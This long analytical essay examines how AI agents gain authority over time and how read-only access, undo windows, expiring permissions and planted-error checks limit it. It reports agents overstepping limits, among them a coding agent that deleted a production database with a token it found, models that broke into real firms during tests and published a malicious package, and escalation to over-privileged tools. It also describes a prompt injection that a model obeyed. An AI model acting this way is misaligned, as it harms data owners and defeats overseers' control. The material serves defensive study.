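Proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, rotating staff, having people regularly do the work without AI, and not letting anyone who gains from an approval grant it. Most of these take time, and organisations usually bring in an agent to save time.

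Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. They doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent's user is expected to authorise a plan of many steps while it is under way. They also doubt that better explanations will solve the problem, because people rarely study explanations closely and may trust a system more simply for offering them. The physicians who followed wrong advice when it came with a citation are an example. Mitchell and colleagues answer the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by saying that nobody has yet demonstrated such AI.

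The best reply to the paper is that nobody needs to watch everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. It compares a guard that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500, and argues that the second is not automatically safer, because a tired reviewer will approve actions without checking them properly. If people review only the few actions that matter, being less vigilant about the rest may do little harm. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial also gives some reason to doubt that skill always fades.

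Mitchell and colleagues accept much of this, since they also propose limits on what an agent may do unasked and automatic checks before human review. The remaining dispute is over how well people will handle the five decisions they still make. Yan's results are discouraging, because the group with fewer prompts approved a larger share of the overreach it saw. Choosing which five decisions to leave to people is also hard. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions by risk for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

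The reply is therefore a good argument against requiring people to approve every action, but a weaker answer to the worry about skill, because no study cited here has followed people who oversee agents for years. It is most convincing for software, where tests can expose many mistakes within minutes. In law, medicine and finance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic itself expects people in those fields to be slower to stop approving each action.

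## What read-only access does and does not prevent

If an organisation cannot count on people to check every approval, it can withhold write access instead. This protection does not weaken as people get tired or come to trust the system, but it prevents only direct changes, and it works only if something other than the model enforces it.

### What a read-only credential guarantees

Software presents a credential, such as a password or an access token, to show what it is allowed to do. Suppose the shop gives its refund assistant a database login that can read customer accounts but cannot change them. The model might misread a clerk's question, or wrongly conclude that a balance needs correcting, and request a change. The database will reject the request, whatever the reason for it, so the assistant cannot change the accounts directly.

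Read-only access to a resource prevents a system from changing it only if the system has no other way to do so. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause the deployment to perform on each resource, directly or through any credential or tool server within its reach. A resource is safe from direct change if that authority includes no operation that writes to it.

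The shop's database login lets the assistant read accounts but not change them. If the assistant can also run commands on a computer where somebody has saved the key to the payment system, it can issue refunds, although nobody meant to give it that access.

The guarantee also assumes that the database checks permissions correctly and that nobody changes the login. These ordinary security assumptions are much easier to test than a model's intentions. An administrator can try to edit a dummy account using the assistant's login and see whether the database blocks the edit.

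### When the model or the application holds the boundary

People also call a system read-only when its only safeguard is an instruction, which is weaker than withholding write access. For example, the shop might give the assistant full access to the database and instruct it never to alter an account. If the model obeyed 99.9% of the time, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 independent occasions would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real failures would probably cluster in unusual situations, which makes them harder to find by testing.

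A tool's description also cannot restrict what its code does. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 MCP tools with their code, and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. The most common problem was a description that listed features the code lacked, which is more of a nuisance than a danger. But about a quarter of the mismatches were undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending it elsewhere. One tool was described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, but its code ran any command it received and saved the changes. A read-only database login would have prevented that tool from changing the salaries.

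Application settings can be stronger, but their defaults are often permissive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source programs that connect models to tools and found that 32 had no approval step for ordinary tool calls by default. An estimated 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry also had no confirmation step of their own.

Some developers had assumed that the client would ask the user for confirmation. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Other tools require a confirmation that the model can supply. When Yao and colleagues asked for a note to be deleted, the model set the "confirm" option itself in five of the programs they tried. That did no harm, because the user wanted the note deleted, but this kind of confirmation does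 not require a person to approve the action.

An application can properly enforce a read-only mode by having its own code refuse every call that isn't a read, but users then depend on that code being correct. The coding tool Cursor markets a Plan Mode that limits its agent to reading until the user approves a plan. Software founder Jer Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in this limit, after an agent deleted files despite being explicitly told to stop.

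### What a system can do by reading

A read request can disclose information. An assistant that searches the web for a company's name and the words "takeover offer" reveals a possible takeover to the search provider, even though it changes nothing. Shi and colleagues also found a tool that was described as converting a PDF on the user's own computer but uploaded the file to an outside service. To prevent disclosure, an organisation has to limit what the system can read and where it can send requests, as well as what it can write.

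The risk depends on the combination of tools a system has. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers cite the programmer Simon Willison's warning about combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions someone else has placed in a document, so a system with all three may send private data to a stranger. Checking tools one at a time would miss this, because whether an email search tool is dangerous may depend on the other tools in the session.

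Permitted reads can also be combined to reveal information the organisation meant to withhold. Suppose an assistant may report a team's average salary but not anyone's individual pay. A team of five averages £50,000, and after one person leaves, the remaining four average £48,000. If those four salaries haven't changed, anyone who asked for both averages can work out that the person who left earned 5 × £50,000 − 4 × £48,000, or £58,000.

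Actions that are each acceptable alone can also cause a problem together. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a €1,500 travel budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Either booking would fit the budget, but together they cost €1,600. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. An adviser without write access could cause the same problem by recommending the flight to one employee and the hotel to another, if each employee checks only their own booking against the budget.

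Labelling a browser or a command line "read" or "write" conveys very little, because a click can open a page or place an order, and a command can list files or erase them. General-purpose tools like these account for much of the recent growth in action tools, so the problem is common. An organisation can restore the distinction only by restricting the accounts and systems the tool works on, for instance by giving the browser a website login that cannot place orders, or by running commands on a disposable copy of the files with no network connection.

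### Advice that other people and programs carry out

Stein notes that agents without action tools can still deceive their users. Users can also act on an agent's unintentional errors, as when an Amazon engineer followed advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki.

Sometimes a program, such as Tallinn's "master" program, carries out the AI's advice automatically, with no person in between. Connecting the AI to such a program would not change the AI's own permissions, so an audit of those permissions would find nothing wrong.

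*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes auditing the connections between agents as well as each agent's permissions. One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. An organisation sets a threshold for how serious a link must be to count. An agent's effective autonomy then includes what it can do itself and what the agents it can influence through those links can do. An adviser that only reads invoices but reports to an agent that pays them would therefore count as able to pay them. This deliberately overstates the danger, since the paying agent may have good checks of its own, but it identifies advisers that deserve a closer look and that a list of permissions would miss.

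Advice can also have large effects when everyone who receives it is free to refuse it. Karnofsky's favourite example of a harmless tool was a route planner, which cannot steer a car or change a traffic light. Suppose 1,000 drivers cross a town each hour. The main road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on it, and a residential street takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars. At first 900 drivers use the main road and 100 use the street, and a planner calculates that the street is nine minutes faster.

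| Drivers who follow advice to switch | Main road | Residential street | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 cars, 29 minutes | 100 cars, 20 minutes | 28.1 minutes |
| 150 | 750 cars, 27.5 minutes | 250 cars, 27.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| 300 | 600 cars, 26 minutes | 400 cars, 35 minutes | 29.6 minutes |

These figures are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. The planner shortens the average journey if it recommends the street to 150 drivers but lengthens it if it recommends the street to 300. In that second case, the drivers who took the advice do worst. Either way, the planner has only read traffic data and displayed a route.

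Drivers each choose their own route, but nobody decides whether the street should carry four times as much traffic, and nobody asked the residents. Human approval is a good check on a bad route for one driver, but neither it nor denying the planner write access limits the total traffic. That would require somebody to measure the traffic and limit how many drivers receive the same advice.

### A deleted database and an outage

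On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, Crane's company, which makes software for car-rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

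Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it could also delete data. One request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the volume. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and its customers had no bookings for some of the people arriving to collect cars.

The project had written rules against unrequested destructive actions. Crane relies heavily on the agent's later "confession" that it had broken them. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but the deletion shows that the rules did not stop the agent.

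Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees on the main facts but reports that the company later recovered all the data. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could already be undone for 48 hours, but deletions through the interface the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

Read-only access to the live system would have prevented this only if it had applied to every credential the agent could reach. Even if Cursor had given the agent only read-only tools for the live database, the token would still have been on the disk. An agent that can run commands and read a file containing a write credential effectively has write access. Making the agent read-only everywhere would also have worked, but then it couldn't have done its job in the staging environment. It would have been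 better to let the agent write only in staging.

Crane says Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but that the token creation process did not make that option obvious. Either way, the easiest token to create gave far more access than its purpose required.

The evidence on Amazon's December 2025 outage is more disputed. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and that the affected service only helps customers track their spending.

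If the Financial Times is right, Kiro could only have recommended deleting the environment if it had had a read-only role, and somebody might have spotted the mistake before acting on it. But Amazon blames the misconfigured role, and an engineer with that role could have followed the recommendation and caused the same outage. Read-only access would therefore almost certainly have stopped the agent from deleting the environment, but it would have been less certain to prevent the outage.

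CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do. The product sets this limit, but the person using the agent can change it. The peer review that Amazon added after the outage is harder for one engineer to waive, and it also covers mistakes that involve no AI.

### A boundary that everyone assumed was there

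In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

In these incidents, the models had tools and orders to break into a target, so the deployments were not advisory. The incidents are still good evidence about boundaries. The limit was in the instructions, and the people running the tests assumed it held, but the network did not enforce it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

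The models responded differently to signs that their surroundings were real. One research model stopped when it realised they were. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.

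Anthropic first thought the models sincerely believed they were in a simulation. After closer study, it concluded that they had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly. A model's beliefs are hard to establish, but a network boundary would have made establishing them much less urgent, because it works the same whether a model is mistaken, reckless or malicious.

The false statement in the instructions may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to dismiss what they saw. Finding every case also took a long time. Anthropic discovered a January 2026 incident only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. A simple test before each run, such as checking that an outside website can't be reached, would probably have exposed the open connection at once.

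Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions using internet access that the institute had deliberately given it. This incident differs from the previous four because no boundary was missing.

### Choosing more power than the task needs

An organisation might grant an agent broad access and rely on it to use only what it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave a model a task and six tools, any of which could complete it. Three tools had lower privileges, and the other three reached more data, affected more users or bypassed safeguards. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

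Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the model used a powerful tool when it had not yet tried a more limited one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 65%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Failures made the models much more likely to escalate. Of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged choices, five came before it had tried any lower-privilege tool, 13 came after one such tool had failed, and 35 came after two had failed. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for a more powerful credential after the one it had did not work.

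Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices, because the tasks were legitimate and there was nothing to refuse. One such method cut a small Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 42% to 7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50% to 61%. An instruction to use the least privilege necessary helped, though less after repeated failures. Training aimed at this specific habit worked better.

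In a follow-up on eight models, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) added a note to each tool's description stating how powerful the tool was. The notes cut over-privileged choices by up to half, but on most models they mainly delayed escalation until every less powerful tool had failed once. In the best result, notes and an instruction together raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 19% to 51%. The improvement is large for a few words of text, but the method is still far too unreliable to serve as a boundary.

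Neither study measures how often this happens in ordinary use, since every scenario offered unnecessary power and most of the tests included failures. Many of the models are also a generation or more behind today's best. The studies also don't compare read access with write access. In one scenario, the task is to change an employee's manager, and all six tools write to the company's records, so read-only access would have blocked all of them, including the correct one.

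Read-only access also doesn't stop a model from reading more than its task requires. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about a user's calendar, which a model could answer with a calendar tool or with one that searches the whole workspace, including email and files. Both tools are read-only, so an organisation that wants to keep the model out of the email also has to limit what the model can read. This is the rule of least privilege, under which a program or person should hold only the permissions its current task needs.

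### Technically sound, but easy to remove

A read-only credential limits what the model can do, but the people who issue credentials can still grant it write access. OpenAI, for example, removed the read-only limit on ChatGPT's email connector by changing the product, without any model having to bypass it. Even strong evidence about how well a boundary works is therefore little guide to how long it will last, and vice versa.

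In their proposal for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues describe an assistant connected to GitHub. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but a common type of access token gives it about 40, 16 of which can write, in every project its user can reach. They cite a reported case in which an agent with such broad access published private code. A token that could only read the one project would have prevented this.

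But the user's next request might be to fix a program that no longer builds, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another project. The user can create a new token each time, or create one broad token and stop thinking about it. People often choose broad tokens for the same reason they choose "always allow", and these tokens can easily remain valid after the task that justified them is finished.

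Read-only access to a live system should last longer where people can get their work done without changing that system. A coding agent that can also write to a test copy is useful every day, so its users have less reason to ask for more access than users of an assistant that can never save anything, who run into that limit several times an hour. Both arrangements block writes to the live system equally well.

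### Drawing the line at irreversible actions

An alternative is to let the system write, but require a person's decision before anything that nobody can undo. This would remove much of the pressure for wider access. It would also require few decisions, since only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of its public API appeared irreversible. The deployment would no longer be advisory, however, and the two lines protect against different things:

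| What the system does | Read-only boundary | Boundary at irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Saves a draft | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Deletes a file that users can restore for 48 hours | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Sends an email to a customer | Blocks it | Requires a person's decision |
| Includes confidential details in a web search | May allow it | Should require a decision, but could easily miss it |
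| Gives bad advice that people follow | Allows it | Allows it |

A read-only rule can allow a web search because the search changes no record. But the search discloses the query to the search provider, and nobody can reverse that. A rule that draws the line at irreversible actions is therefore stricter about disclosure than a read-only rule.

It is also harder to enforce, because software has to identify which actions are irreversible. Trofimov and Novikov checked the labels on 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry and found that only 12.9% meaningfully indicated whether the tool was destructive. The labels provide no way to specify how to undo an action.

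Applications could ask for approval before running any tool that lacks a label marking it as safe. Yao and colleagues estimated the effect of this policy for 25 applications. Across all pairings of an application with a destructive tool, the share that run without enforced approval would fall from 61% to about 5%. But among tools that looked destructive and turned out not to be, the share that triggered a prompt would rise from 33% to 83%, and these needless prompts would add to approval fatigue.

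Even a genuine undo has limits. A company can withdraw an offer to a supplier, but the supplier may already have started work because of it. An agent may also not know whether its action went through. If it pays an invoice and never receives confirmation, a second payment may be a duplicate, while a refund request may be for money that was never sent. Somebody also has to notice the mistake in time. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour undo window would have been ample, but a small error repeated across thousands of records might go unnoticed for months.

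Designers can make more actions reversible. Trofimov and Novikov suggest price quotes and temporary holds, which would have solved the travel problem. The agent could have asked for both prices, seen that they came to €1,600 and booked neither. Railway's delay on deletions similarly protects customers from their own mistakes as well as an agent's.

For ordinary office and coding work, a rule against irreversible actions will probably last longer than a ban on all write access, because it lets people delegate most of what they want to. Read-only access is still the better protection for anything whose loss or alteration would do serious harm, because nobody has to predict which changes could be reversed. An organisation can use both by giving the AI read-only access to its live database and payment system, and write access with a reliable undo almost everywhere else.

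## How to detect and limit a gradual gain in authority

Read-only access and rules about irreversible actions work only while they stay in place. People usually loosen them a little at a time, comparing each new arrangement only with the previous one. To notice the total change, an organisation has to compare its current arrangement with the one it first approved.

### A baseline to compare against

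For the shop's refund assistant, the original record could be three short lists: what the assistant may read (customer accounts and orders), what it may change (nothing) and what it may do without a person's approval (only give advice). If the assistant is later allowed to act, the record should also include numerical limits, such as the largest refund it may pay, because raising a limit increases its authority without adding a new permission. Google planned this kind of change when it sought to widen the operating range of its cooling system.

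The lists should cover everything the system can reach, including access nobody meant to give it, such as the token the PocketOS agent found. Parisel points out that an agent may be able to approve access to data it cannot read, which an ordinary review of its permissions could miss.

Many baselines already include more permissions than needed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which the accounts of people and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions, and another study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. An assistant that starts with broad permissions can use more of them each month without anyone granting it new ones.

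### Six indicators

Once there is a baseline, an organisation can track several measures against it. Each has a blind spot:

| Indicator | What a change may mean | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions added since approval | Somebody has granted write access or connected a new service | Growing use of old permissions, higher limits, and other programs that carry out the advice |
| Share of calls that write | The system is acting more and looking things up less | A single damaging write among thousands of reads |
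| Share of calls that are irreversible | Mistakes are becoming harder to repair | Actions with wrong labels, and reads that disclose secrets |
| Time spent per approval | People are checking less, if it falls | A reviewer who leaves the window open, or who has become faster through skill |
| Share of advice overturned | People are checking less, if it falls | The difference between worse checking and better advice |
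| Share of planted errors caught | Checking has become less effective, if it falls | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |

The first three describe the system, and an organisation can usually compute them from its logs. The others describe the people supervising it. A deployment can look stable on one set while changing quickly on the other, so an organisation needs some of each.

The share of advice overturned is easy to collect but can mislead, for much the same reason that approval rates do. Suppose the refund assistant is wrong in 4% of cases and clerks catch three-quarters of its errors, so they overturn 3% of its advice. A year later they overturn only 1%. The assistant's error rate may have fallen to about 1.3% while clerks still catch three-quarters of the errors, in which case about 33 wrong refunds would get through in 10,000 cases. Or the error rate may still be 4% and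 clerks may now catch only a quarter of the errors, in which case 300 would get through.

An organisation can distinguish these scenarios by planting errors, because it knows how many it planted. This makes planted errors the best of the six measures, but they also take the most work. Someone has to invent realistic mistakes, keep them from doing harm and prevent reviewers from learning to recognise the tests.

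### Six small changes

Suppose the shop's managers review the assistant every quarter and investigate any measure that has changed by at least 15 percentage points since the last review. They also slip 20 wrong recommendations into the clerks' work each quarter and cancel any resulting refunds before they are paid.

| Quarter | What changed | Refunds a clerk decides | Planted errors caught | Wrong refunds stopped |
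|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The assistant only advises | 100% | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| 1 | It can save draft replies | 100% | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| 2 | It can pay a refund once a clerk approves | 100% | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| 3 | It pays refunds under £5 by itself | 88% | 13 of 20 | 57% |
| 4 | The limit rises to £10 | 76% | 12 of 20 | 46% |
| 5 | The limit rises to £20 | 63% | 11 of 20 | 35% |
| 6 | The limit rises to £30 | 50% | 10 of 20 | 25% |

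The last column is the share of refunds a clerk decides multiplied by the share of errors clerks catch, assuming mistakes are equally common in large and small refunds. Its biggest fall in one quarter is 13 points, so the managers never investigate. If they had compared each quarter with the start, they would have seen a 23-point fall by quarter 3, when the assistant was paying only the smallest refunds by itself.

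If 200 of every 10,000 refunds are wrong, 40 of them get through at the start and 150 by quarter 6. The shop might reasonably accept this, because the unchecked refunds are small and the clerks' time is expensive. But the managers never made that choice, since they approved six separate changes, none of which looked like a decision to let three-quarters of the wrong refunds through.

Counting permissions would have given little warning here. The assistant gained permission to save drafts and pay refunds in the first two quarters, but after that the count could have stayed the same while clerks lost half of their decisions.

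The results of the planted-error tests would also be less clear in practice than in the table. With only 20 tests, a fall from 16 to 15 could easily be chance, and even a fall from 16 to 10 might be. A steady decline over seven rounds is better evidence, which is another reason to keep the old results.

### Permissions that outlast their use

Some of the authority a system accumulates is no longer needed. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "privilege creep" for a permission that an agent can still use after the last step that justified it. The paper's method, also called CreepScope, measures this by following an agent through a task and recording which permissions it could use at each step, whether or not it used them.

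It has two main measures. Capability-Step Exposure counts the permissions the agent has at each step but does not need for that step, then adds up the counts:

exposure = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of permissions available at step t, Pₜ is the set that step requires, and the backslash means "except for". Residual Privilege Debt is the number of permissions still available after the task ends.

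Suppose the refund assistant handles a complaint in five steps, each of which needs one permission. The shop could grant all five permissions at the start, add each one when the assistant first needs it, or lend each one for a single step. The table shows how many unnecessary permissions the assistant has at each step:

| Step | All granted at the start | Added when needed, then kept | Lent for one step |
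|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Read the account | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Pay the refund | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Email the customer | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Close the complaint | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Capability-Step Exposure** | **20** | **10** | **0** |
| **Residual Privilege Debt** | **5** | **5** | **0** |

Half of the 20 comes from permissions the assistant has before it needs them (4 + 3 + 2 + 1), and half from permissions it keeps after their last use (1 + 2 + 3 + 4). Granting each permission only when it is needed removes just the first half. Yu and colleagues therefore report exposure after last use separately, as their direct measure of privilege creep. Granting everything at the start and adding permissions as needed are equally bad by that measure.

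They applied these arrangements to 12 invented workflows of four to seven steps, four each in file storage, communication and cloud operations. Mean exposure was 117.33 when the agent had every permission in the relevant domain, 26 when it had only the permissions the task needed but had them all from the start, 13 when it gained those permissions as needed and kept them, and 0 when it borrowed each for one step. The agent ended with an average of 22.33 permissions under full access, 5.5 under both arrangements that let it keep what the task needed, and 0 under borrowing.

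The zero is guaranteed because the program that lends the permissions uses the same answer key as the program that scores them. The 26 and 13 are almost as predictable. A workflow of n steps, each needing one new permission, has an exposure of n(n − 1) if the agent starts with every permission and half that if it gains them as needed. Equal numbers of workflows with four, five, six and seven steps would average exactly 26 and 13. The results therefore show that the measures behave as intended, but not how much unneeded authority real agents have.

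A smaller test shows why leftover permissions can matter. Yu and colleagues had Qwen2 7B, a small open model, read, draft, send and archive messages in a simulated mail program. In 12 of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The model tried to do so every time. It succeeded in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It finished its assigned work in all 24 runs. The test covered one model and one workflow, and repeated runs gave the same result, so it shows that expiring permissions can contain a mistake, but not how often they would.

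The same count could work over months. A permission that the assistant last needed in March and still has at the end of December would add nine permission-months. This would help find forgotten access, but it would miss most of what happened in the shop, because the assistant uses its permission to pay refunds every day. Someone would also have to decide which uses were justified, which the researchers had decided in advance for their own workflows.

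### What the incident records contain

Incident databases contain some cases in which an AI agent's authority lasted longer or grew broader than its purpose required. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) starts from 3,754 records in two public databases and classifies 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI agent and the people using or encountering it. The paper defines agents broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants.

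One of their 12 categories is "overextension of delegated authority", in which permissions or decisions that people delegated for one purpose gradually extend into broader activities. It contains 44 of the 695 incidents, or about 6%.

In 16 of these incidents, a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and the problem was mostly disclosure of information. Microsoft Copilot, for instance, could still return material from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. In the other 28, the system worked more independently, and the problem was usually an action it took. Wang and colleagues include Amazon's Kiro outage in this group. They argue that the agent took over both an engineer's permissions and the engineer's place in a process that normally required two people.

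These are only loose examples of autonomy creep. Kiro received its operator's permissions all at once, and Copilot kept old access instead of gaining more. The 44 cases show that authority can cause harm outside the purpose it was granted for, but not that each organisation let an adviser's powers grow step by step.

The 6% figure also does not measure how common the problem is. The databases record failures that became public, so an organisation whose assistant has gained much authority without an accident will not appear in them. When the researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230. Incident reports also rarely describe the approval requirements in force, so researchers can seldom reconstruct how a system gained its authority.

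Wang and colleagues warn against treating a long period without trouble as a safeguard, because in that time permissions can outlast the conditions that justified them. The shop's managers would have had this problem if they had waited for a serious mistake before checking.

### Permissions that expire

An organisation can limit an agent's gradual gain in authority by making its permissions temporary. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and receives others for a limited time. The agent's owner decides in advance which permissions it can receive, and the agent cannot get any others unless the policy changes. A separate program issues the credentials, so the limits do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

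An agent that borrows permissions uses up a budget that refills over time. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting permissions by power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A loan uses more of the budget as the agent gets closer to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something, which is dangerous. It uses 1.5 times as much once the agent's session has involved one of the three, and 3 times as much after two. The issuer refuses a loan that would add the third. Repeated requests also use more of the budget. When a loan expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to its baseline permissions.

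The agent sees these costs while it plans, so it could choose a cheaper route or return a permission early. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, so we don't know whether agents would do this reliably.

If the agent keeps needing the same extra permission for legitimate work, the owner receives a request to change the baseline. This would be a clear improvement on gradual drift, because each change would be a dated decision by an identifiable person. But an owner who grants every such request would end up in the same position as the shop, even with a complete record of the changes.

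Requiring a new approval each time the AI's authority widens is therefore most useful if the approver sees the total change since the start. In quarter 5, the shop's manager should see "from no payments to £20 without a clerk", because "from £10 to £20" sounds minor. It would also help if the approver did not save time by agreeing. Utah's prescription pilots do part of this by setting out all the steps in advance, along with the conditions for moving from one to the next.

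### Permissions that fit the task

Task-based scoping limits an agent's permissions from the start: software reads a description of the task and grants only the permissions the task seems to need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on an invented company with six departments, using 600 written tasks and 15 possible permissions. Noyan trained the main classifier, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100.

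Noyan gave each of the 15 permissions 1 to 3 points according to its risk, so an agent with all of them had 31 points of exposure. Limiting each agent to what its department might ever need reduced this by 27.9%, to about 22 points. Adding the task classifier raised the total reduction to 84.4%, leaving about 5 points.

That is a large reduction, but the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needs, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the combined system, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they required.

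Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a necessary permission, and average precision (roughly, the share of granted permissions that the task needed) had to be at least 0.90. None of the settings met both. At the settings Noyan used to compare them, Claude Haiku 4.5 left 11% of tasks without a necessary permission, compared with 21% for the small classifier, but it granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the classifier.

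Refusals can contribute to creep because they create pressure for broader permissions. If an office gave its agents 100 such tasks a day, they would be unable to finish about 23 without extra access, and somebody would probably soon ask for broader default permissions. The classifier also relies on the task description, so a misleading one can make it grant too much access.

Noyan tried adding fixed rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. These rules made no difference when the classifier was working. Without it, they cut three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, so Noyan recommends enforcing such rules when an agent actually tries to use both.

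### When a change makes a new product

Some laws require a company to return to the regulator or reassess its product when the product changes enough. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that medical device makers in the United States must generally submit a new marketing application if a software change could significantly alter safety and effectiveness.

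AI software changes often, so the FDA also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes future changes in advance. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that a maker can make the changes in its plan without a new application for each one, and that the guidance explains when other changes still require one.

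A plan of this kind suits retraining a radiology tool on more images. It would be much harder to argue that letting the same tool report scans without a radiologist is a routine update. The exemption for clinical advice is a further check, because software would lose it if it began to carry out its own recommendations.

The EU's AI Act has a similar idea, "substantial modification". In Sysart's summary, this is a change made after a system is on the market or in service that was not foreseen or planned for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. A provider that plans for greater autonomy from the start may therefore avoid a later reassessment, though it would have to disclose the plan in the original assessment.

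It is less clear whether removing human review counts as a substantial change. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. By the same reasoning, a lender that stopped reviewing its software's credit decisions would still be using the software to assess credit. Ending the review might count as a substantial change only because it affects compliance, for example with the duty to make human oversight possible.

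The rules can also apply to a customer that makes the change itself. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, explains that an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on its provider's duties under Article 25(1). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification, which may settle some of these questions before the high-risk rules take effect.

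Both regimes usefully compare a product with what somebody originally assessed, which the shop's managers failed to do. But they cover medical devices and high-risk systems. An assistant that answers email or pays small refunds would normally fall outside both, so its owner would have to choose to adopt a similar rule.

### Who can see the change

The indicators are spread across organisations that each see part of what is happening:

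| Who | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation using the system | Its own permissions, logs, approvals and planted errors | Whether many others are making the same changes |
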